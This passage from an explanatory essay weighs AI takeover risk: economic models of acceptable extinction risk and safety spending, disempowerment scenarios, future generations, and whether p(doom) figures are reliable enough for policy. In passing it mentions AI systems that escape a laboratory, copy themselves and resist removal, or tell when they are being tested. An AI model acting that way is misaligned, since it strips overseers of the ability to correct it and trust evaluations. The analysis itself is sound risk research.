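| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would raise average wellbeing on Jones's scale only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify at most a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of extinction if the economy otherwise stood still. Ordinary growth would deliver about half of the gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7%. Longer lives matter much more, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. Halving the death rate adds about a third to the discounted value of the future, which alone would justify a 25% risk.

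Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original 5% and sets γ at 2 should therefore be almost indifferent about building the AI if it only makes people richer, and strongly in favour if it doubles their lifespan. But the model compares only adopting the AI now with never adopting it. Jones notes that waiting until the risk falls may be better than either. An online extension of his first model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause, and pausing is best in some of its corrected calculations.

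Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter limit. In their model, growth can explode only if AI takes over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. The best outcome is therefore a takeover by an AI whose goals match people's. Catastrophe comes either from an AI misaligned at the start or from one that goes wrong later and can't be corrected. Society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction if growth is 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% without one, the discount rate is 3%, and risk aversion is 1.5. The limit rises to 45% if risk aversion is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2.

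This extreme sensitivity comes largely from the high value of life in their model. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, as if someone could live on roughly a dollar a year. With risk aversion at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, with everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. So the 0.28% figure is weak evidence that society should reject a risk of 1% or 5%, unless extinction is far worse than people's ordinary choices about safety suggest.

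### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) models what share of GDP people should spend on making AI safer, assuming that they will build it. The baseline is a 1% risk of extinction, ten years away. In that baseline, spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and unlimited spending could remove half.

In this calculation, a life in ten years' time is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing half of a 1% risk is then worth 0.5% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP. The first money spent is worthwhile if this 60%, multiplied by the effectiveness of a year's GDP (0.5) and the number of years (10), is greater than 1. Here the product is 3, so people should spend until the safety gained from another dollar is worth less than the consumption given up. That happens at 15.8% of GDP a year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

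| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

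More effective spending can lower the best budget, because less money is then needed. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

At the baseline settings of Jones's model, spending on safety is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above roughly 0.3%. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly, so the best amount to spend in the model is zero. The AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, just above the threshold. The threshold depends partly on the equation Jones chose, in which the first million dollars buys hardly more safety per dollar than the first billion. If the first few researchers would find the easiest improvements, a small budget could be worthwhile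 at a much lower risk.

Effectiveness is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and it's hard to see how AI safety research could absorb trillions of dollars. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 is also a reason for caution. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but at $10 million per life, avoiding that risk would be worth around 35% of GDP. Either people were willing to give up far too little, or the formula overstates what they would pay.

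Growiec and Prettner calculate an even higher willingness to pay. With risk aversion set to 1, society would give up as much as 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This figure can't serve as a budget because it is the most people would pay for complete safety, which no available measure provides.

### Takeovers that leave people alive

Calculations based on statistical lives assign little or no loss to a takeover that most people survive. Christiano's 2023 estimates imply that most people would survive in about half of takeovers.

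*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and the loss of people's influence over their future. That loss is permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining their influence. A long period without recovery isn't enough to prove that.

How long disempowerment lasts can matter more than how bad it is. Suppose humanity would otherwise have another thousand good years, and that life under AI rule is 40% worse. Humanity would lose the equivalent of 400 good years if disempowerment were permanent, but only 20 if people regained control after 50 years.

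Sienicki and Sienicki also separate outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

*Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. The last term covers gradual routes, such as the slow handover of decisions that Sotala described. The paper gives no probabilities, so the ones used here are invented. If a catastrophe has a 5% chance and *Q* is 70%, the catastrophic route contributes 1.5%. A 2% chance of gradual disempowerment would bring the total to 3.5%, so an analyst who counted only catastrophes would miss more than half of the risk. Carlsmith's chain leaves out gradual disempowerment in this way, because it requires a trillion dollars of damage before humanity loses power.

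His last premise determines how much of his 5.4% chance of disempowerment counts as an existential loss. If only existential catastrophes count, the expected loss is 5.1% of the value of humanity's future using his 95% probability for this premise, and 2.2% using the superforecasters' 40%.

It would be odd, though, to count the other cases as harmless. If losing power in those cases is still a fifth as bad as an existential catastrophe, the expected losses are 5.2% and 2.8%, and the ratio falls to 1.8. But someone who gives 40% because the AIs might run the world better than people do would count some takeovers as gains. We can't tell from the 40% alone which view the superforecasters held, so the loss it implies is less certain than the probability.

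### Future generations

If humanity could survive another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion people could yet be born. If they count equally with people alive today, extinction is 12,500 times as large a loss as the deaths of everyone now living. Few estimates of the probability differ by that large a factor. Someone who puts the risk at 0.001% and counts future people would calculate a larger expected loss than someone who puts it at 10% and doesn't count them.

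Discounting is one way to limit this. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/23,000 of a life today. But it is hard to explain why someone's death should matter less merely because it happens later. Discounting can also have strange results. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with a discount rate of 3% a year, fast growth is worth certain extinction as long as the extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover, because everything after that counts for almost nothing. They note that without discounting, an endless future is infinitely valuable, so no amount of growth could justify ending it.

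Discounting the future less can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, less discounting cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation gains from the longer lives. Part of that increase comes from faster population growth, but even without it, someone who counts all future people equally would accept a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan forever. This assumes that people would never achieve the same medical progress without AI. If they would achieve it a century later, AI adds only a century of longer lives, and almost none of that risk is worth taking.

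The philosopher David Thorstad objects that humanity may not have a long future to lose, because other dangers would continue after it survived AI. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century. Humanity would then survive nine more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk raises that average to ten, a gain of one century. If the risk is 1% per century, the average rises from 99 to 100, which is the same gain. Someone who thinks the world is very dangerous and will stay that way therefore can't use a million-year future to justify reducing the danger now.

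The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10% this century but 0.1% in each later one, removing this century's risk adds an expected 100 centuries, compared with one if the risk stayed at 10%. Growiec and Prettner partly support this reply. They show that a constant background risk has exactly the same effect as a higher discount rate, but they think the background risk is small. Natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and nuclear and biological weapons might reduce that by a factor of ten or a hundred. It is much less clear whether AI would make later centuries safer, since it could help design both vaccines and pathogens. The value of preventing a takeover therefore depends on the risk in later centuries, for which there is even less evidence than for the risk of a takeover.

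Another objection is that when the stakes are vast, tiny probabilities can determine the conclusion. With 100 trillion future people at stake, a project with a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 expected lives, more than a project certain to save 5,000. But if the true chance is 1 in 10 trillion, the first project would save only ten expected lives, and nobody can tell such small probabilities apart. Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold isn't a good solution, because a million people who each reduced the risk by one in a billion would together reduce it by 0.1%.

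This objection has much less force against a risk of 1% or more, which governments already take seriously in other areas. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on counting future generations. They say that counting them fully would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which no democratic government could impose. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending than governments undertake. Their argument seems right if the risk in the next decade or two is near 1%. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' lower estimates, the case may still depend on counting future people.

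### Insurance estimates for imagined disasters

All these calculations require someone to supply a probability of catastrophe. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate losses from detailed scenarios. Their precedent is a US government terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario, a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

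For AI, an agency would write a similarly precise account of a disaster. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do on average. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss per year. If the underwriters expected an AI-assisted attack on a power grid once every 50 years, with average damage of $200 billion, the expected loss would be $4 billion a year, whereas an analyst who relied only on past events would enter zero. The agency would add this loss to those from other scenarios and from past events, publish the total, and write the next scenario.

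Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that a story isn't judged more likely because it is frightening. An underwriter can accept that a scenario would be devastating and still judge that it will almost never happen. This fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, and a single badly inflated estimate could then lead a regulator to ban a technology. Nobody can check an estimate for an event that never occurs. The mathematical model assumes that errors in the estimated damage average out to zero, but underwriters who share a mistaken picture of AI would all err in the same direction.

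The method is better suited to large, recoverable disasters than to takeover. Insurers know how to price damaged buildings and interrupted business, so they might usefully estimate the chance and cost of a disaster on the scale of Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage. They have no comparable experience with permanent disempowerment. The calculations also require a finite average loss, so they don't work for anyone who places infinite value on humanity's future.

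## Whether the numbers are reliable enough to use

To decide what to ban or how much to spend based on expected losses, a government would need a probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that none of the published figures is reliable enough for this. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately. But they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom. If it forbids a developer to release a model openly because of a 10% estimate of catastrophe, for example, the developer can reasonably ask how that estimate was made.

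### Where a probability could come from

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a reference class, and AI takeover has no obvious one. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

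A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics gives a rough idea of how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects measurements of AI to a loss of control, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

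This objection is stronger for some factors than for others. Researchers have years of data on how fast AI improves, so they have some basis for estimating the chance that someone builds a very capable system by a given date. They also have some measurements of how often models misbehave, but almost no evidence on whether one system could dominate the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimates of rare dangers, because no realistic record would show whether she exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores higher, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under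 one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

Those totals are so large because only one event in a hundred helps tell the forecasters apart, and because luck affects the two sets of events differently. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. So we can find out who exaggerates the chance of rare events in general. It is still unclear whether someone good at forecasting rare coups and earthquakes is also good at forecasting AI takeover, because takeover has no reference class.

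Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. They add that scoring rules heavily penalize a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best by choosing the higher end of their range. This last point is weaker, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the mean, about 0.5%, which is also the right figure to use in a decision.

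They don't examine reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Even if they are right about the burden of proof, that gives no reason to think the risk is low.

### What the public hears

Hubinger's 10% provoked the more common complaint that a precise figure makes a guess look like a finding. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that listeners draw this conclusion because most of the probabilities they meet, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving surgery, come from a known procedure. If a financial adviser gave a portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and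 later admitted to guessing, the client would be angry even if the guess had been sincere.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* replies that a probability is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much evidence supports it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a weighted coin if you have no idea which way it is weighted. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask for that separately.

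That is right about what a probability means, but people who read a headline can't ask. They may not even get the right date. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismisses Hubinger's figure as "a hunch with a percent sign". She quotes his "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as "by 2030". The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the same date. The date may have come from Coxon, who wrote about the end of the decade. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

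Warnings without numbers, which Gold wants researchers to give, are even easier to misread. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%. If she had just called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how much her meaning differed from theirs.

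A better solution is to report the probability and the quality of the evidence separately. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of ways to estimate existential risks, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how confident its authors are. Hubinger could have written "more than 10%, with low confidence, from my own judgement and no model". This would have answered much of Gold's complaint, though newspapers might still have printed only the 10%.

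### Do decisions need a probability?

People who defend the numbers often say that every decision implies a probability, even if no one states it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers had warned NASA not to launch. As with AI takeover, the engineers had no large trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities. But the engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights, so they had better evidence than anyone has about takeover.

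The claim is true in a limited sense. Suppose a safety rule costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1,000 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%:

$100 billion / (0.1 × $1,000 trillion) = 0.001

A government's decision to reject the rule doesn't reveal how likely it thinks a takeover is, because the decision also depends on how effective it thinks the rule would be and how large it thinks the loss would be. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. But a government that thinks the risk is 1% might also reject the rule if it thinks the rule would remove less than a hundredth of that risk.

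A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a p(doom) includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Someone who says 2% because they expect strict regulation can't use the 2% as an argument against regulation. Policymakers need two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it, and few forecasters publish both.

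Another defence is that numbers expose disagreements. As Astral Codex Ten notes, "unlikely" could mean a 5% or a 25% chance of landing people on Mars by 2050, and a space agency might make different plans for each. Carlsmith's six premises revealed which steps he and the superforecasters disagreed about, whereas a single total would have hidden this.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging overall probabilities is useful. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even with a perfect forecast, they wouldn't have known that laptops and games consoles would supply much of it. Similarly, a government that knew the probability of takeover was exactly 5% still wouldn't know whether to worry about one system that escapes from a laboratory or about thousands that gradually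 take over the economy. This is a good objection to a bare p(doom), but a much weaker one to an estimate broken into steps or scenarios.

Defenders also argue that even a very wide range rules out certainty in either direction. Expert opinion alone doesn't show this, since Carlsmith's reviewers went as low as 0.00002%. The argument is stronger when it relies on the structure of the estimate, which multiplies four factors. If someone will almost certainly build a capable system, a one-in-a-million chance of takeover by a single system requires the other three factors to be around 1% each, or one of them to be extremely low. A 90% chance requires the four factors to average more than 97%. Either estimate requires great confidence on questions with little evidence. Ruling out both still leaves a range of about 0.1% to 60%, and a policy that makes sense at one end could be absurd at the other.

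### Comparing the methods

*Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) found that no estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a suitably rigorous method. Beard and colleagues later reviewed dozens of estimates for dangers such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and rated ten methods on four criteria. These were rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it measures and reports what nobody knows), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much it helps people choose policies and explain them).

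| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract arguments about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
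| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal judgements, and no method scores best on every criterion. Large models score best on quality, but they exist only for subjects like climate and epidemics, where scientists have theories and data to build them from. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

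A Bayesian network resembles a fault tree but allows any event to affect the probability of any later one, so it can represent links between premises that simpler models leave out. But if the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises could depend on which earlier ones were true, the network would need 63 probabilities instead of six, and with so little evidence, most of them would be guesses.

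For AI, Beard and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, in which experts explain their reasons, see other people's and then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried something close to this in its tournament and the follow-up project, which produced a much better record of why people disagree but very little agreement.

Using the same method doesn't guarantee similar answers. The review describes two estimates of the risk that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers differed by a factor of about four million.

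Seth Baum, who worked on the AI fault tree described earlier, replied to the review. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he points out that the methods with better results are generally harder to use. The table mostly supports him, though surveys that favour better forecasters are hard to run and still score poorly. Baum also argues that many reviewed estimates cover only the first event, such as a nuclear war, and leave out whether civilisation would survive it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but think researchers could easily improve on both. Setting out the reasoning behind an estimate, for instance, takes almost no effort.

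The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project, tries to make forecasts checkable by including smaller disasters. According to Harford, it has AI systems forecast harms from AI that range from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts for the largest are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from the smaller losses. Extrapolation works for asteroids because large and small ones obey the same physics, but a thousand deaths from faulty medical software would be little evidence about whether an AI could seize power and keep it.

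### Correcting for a flawed argument

An estimate can also be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including this possibility. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that calculates a probability gives only P(X | A). Suppose a model puts the risk at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total is nearly six times the model's figure:

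0.001 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0059, or 0.59%

Now suppose a model says 60%, has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 2%. The total is about half the model's figure:

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.31, or 31%

The correction moves every estimate towards what someone would believe without the argument, and it can multiply a very low estimate many times. The lowest figure from Carlsmith's reviewers, 0.00002%, would rise about 500-fold, to 0.01%, if there were a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it was wrong and a 1% risk in that case. High estimates are harder to shift. A sceptic would have to give the argument less than a 1.7% chance of being sound to bring a 60% estimate below 1%, even if the risk is zero when the argument fails. Doubting a pessimist's model is therefore not enough reason to ignore it.

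Carlsmith's 5% estimate would change only a little if we allowed for a 30% chance that his argument is flawed. The total would be 3.8% if the risk given a flawed argument were 1%, and 6.5% if it were 10%.

Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether an argument's theory is adequate, whether its model applies the theory properly, and whether its calculations are correct. Even simple calculations go wrong surprisingly often, and about 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dose error. For AI takeover, though, calculation errors are probably the smallest worry. If the theory that capable AIs will seek power has an 80% chance of being adequate, the model has a 70% chance of applying it properly, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has only a 55% chance of being sound. A second, independent argument would reduce the danger of relying on a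 mistake, but most published estimates rest on the same few ideas about goals and power.

The formula needs two more numbers that nobody can measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this turns any model's output back into a guess. They are right, but trying several values for those numbers still shows whether the possibility of error matters. The correction also doesn't apply to a forecaster who has already allowed for being wrong, because it would count the same doubt twice.

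### Acting without an agreed number

As Baum points out, a measure that reduces the risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Few measures have no downside, but some have downsides so small that the exact risk matters little. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he notes that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million expected lives. The 0.1 is a guess too, but a reduction a thousand times smaller would still save about 8,000 expected lives.

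Judging more expensive policies requires comparing them across the whole range of estimates. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. Suppose also that closer monitoring of AI companies costs $50 billion and removes 10% of the risk, preparing to halt AI development at short notice costs $1 trillion and removes 30%, and halting it now costs $20 trillion and removes 50%. The table shows the expected gain or loss from each policy, in trillions of dollars.

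| Risk without the policy | Monitor | Prepare to halt | Halt now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | +0.05 | −0.7 | −19.5 |
| 1% | +0.95 | +2 | −15 |
| 10% | +9.95 | +29 | +30 |

Preparing to halt is never more than $1 trillion worse than the best policy for that level of risk, while each of the others can be about $20 trillion worse. A government could therefore choose to prepare even if its advisers disagreed about the risk. But it would have to trust the invented assumption that preparation removes 30% of the risk. If preparation removed only 3%, monitoring would be better in every row. Choosing a policy this way depends less on the probability of catastrophe and more on how well the policies work, which is also uncertain but easier to study.

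Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Only monitoring comes close to meeting that standard here, and if the risk is 10%, it is worth $20 trillion less than a halt. A reader asked them whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The challenge is fair, because their standard rules out policies that don't help at the lowest estimate but not those that don't help at the highest. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that forecast has no reference class either.

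The comparison still multiplies probabilities by losses. *Democratising Risk* criticises this way of making decisions under uncertainty, and argues that defining existential risk as a loss of value ties the field to one group's values. A government can avoid part of this problem by stating which outcomes it wants to prevent, such as mass deaths or the loss of elected control, without assigning a value to humanity's future.

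A government can also base its policy on what AI systems can do. For example, it could require outside inspection of any model that, in tests, copies itself to other computers and resists removal. Companies would know the rule in advance, and nobody would have to agree on a p(doom) to apply it. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of such milestones are more useful than forecasts of extinction, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

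Choosing a threshold still requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable below it, and a poorly chosen test may miss the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, agreed with a 96% Metaculus forecast that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. Models that can tell they are being tested make the problem worse. Even when a threshold is clear, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models showed.
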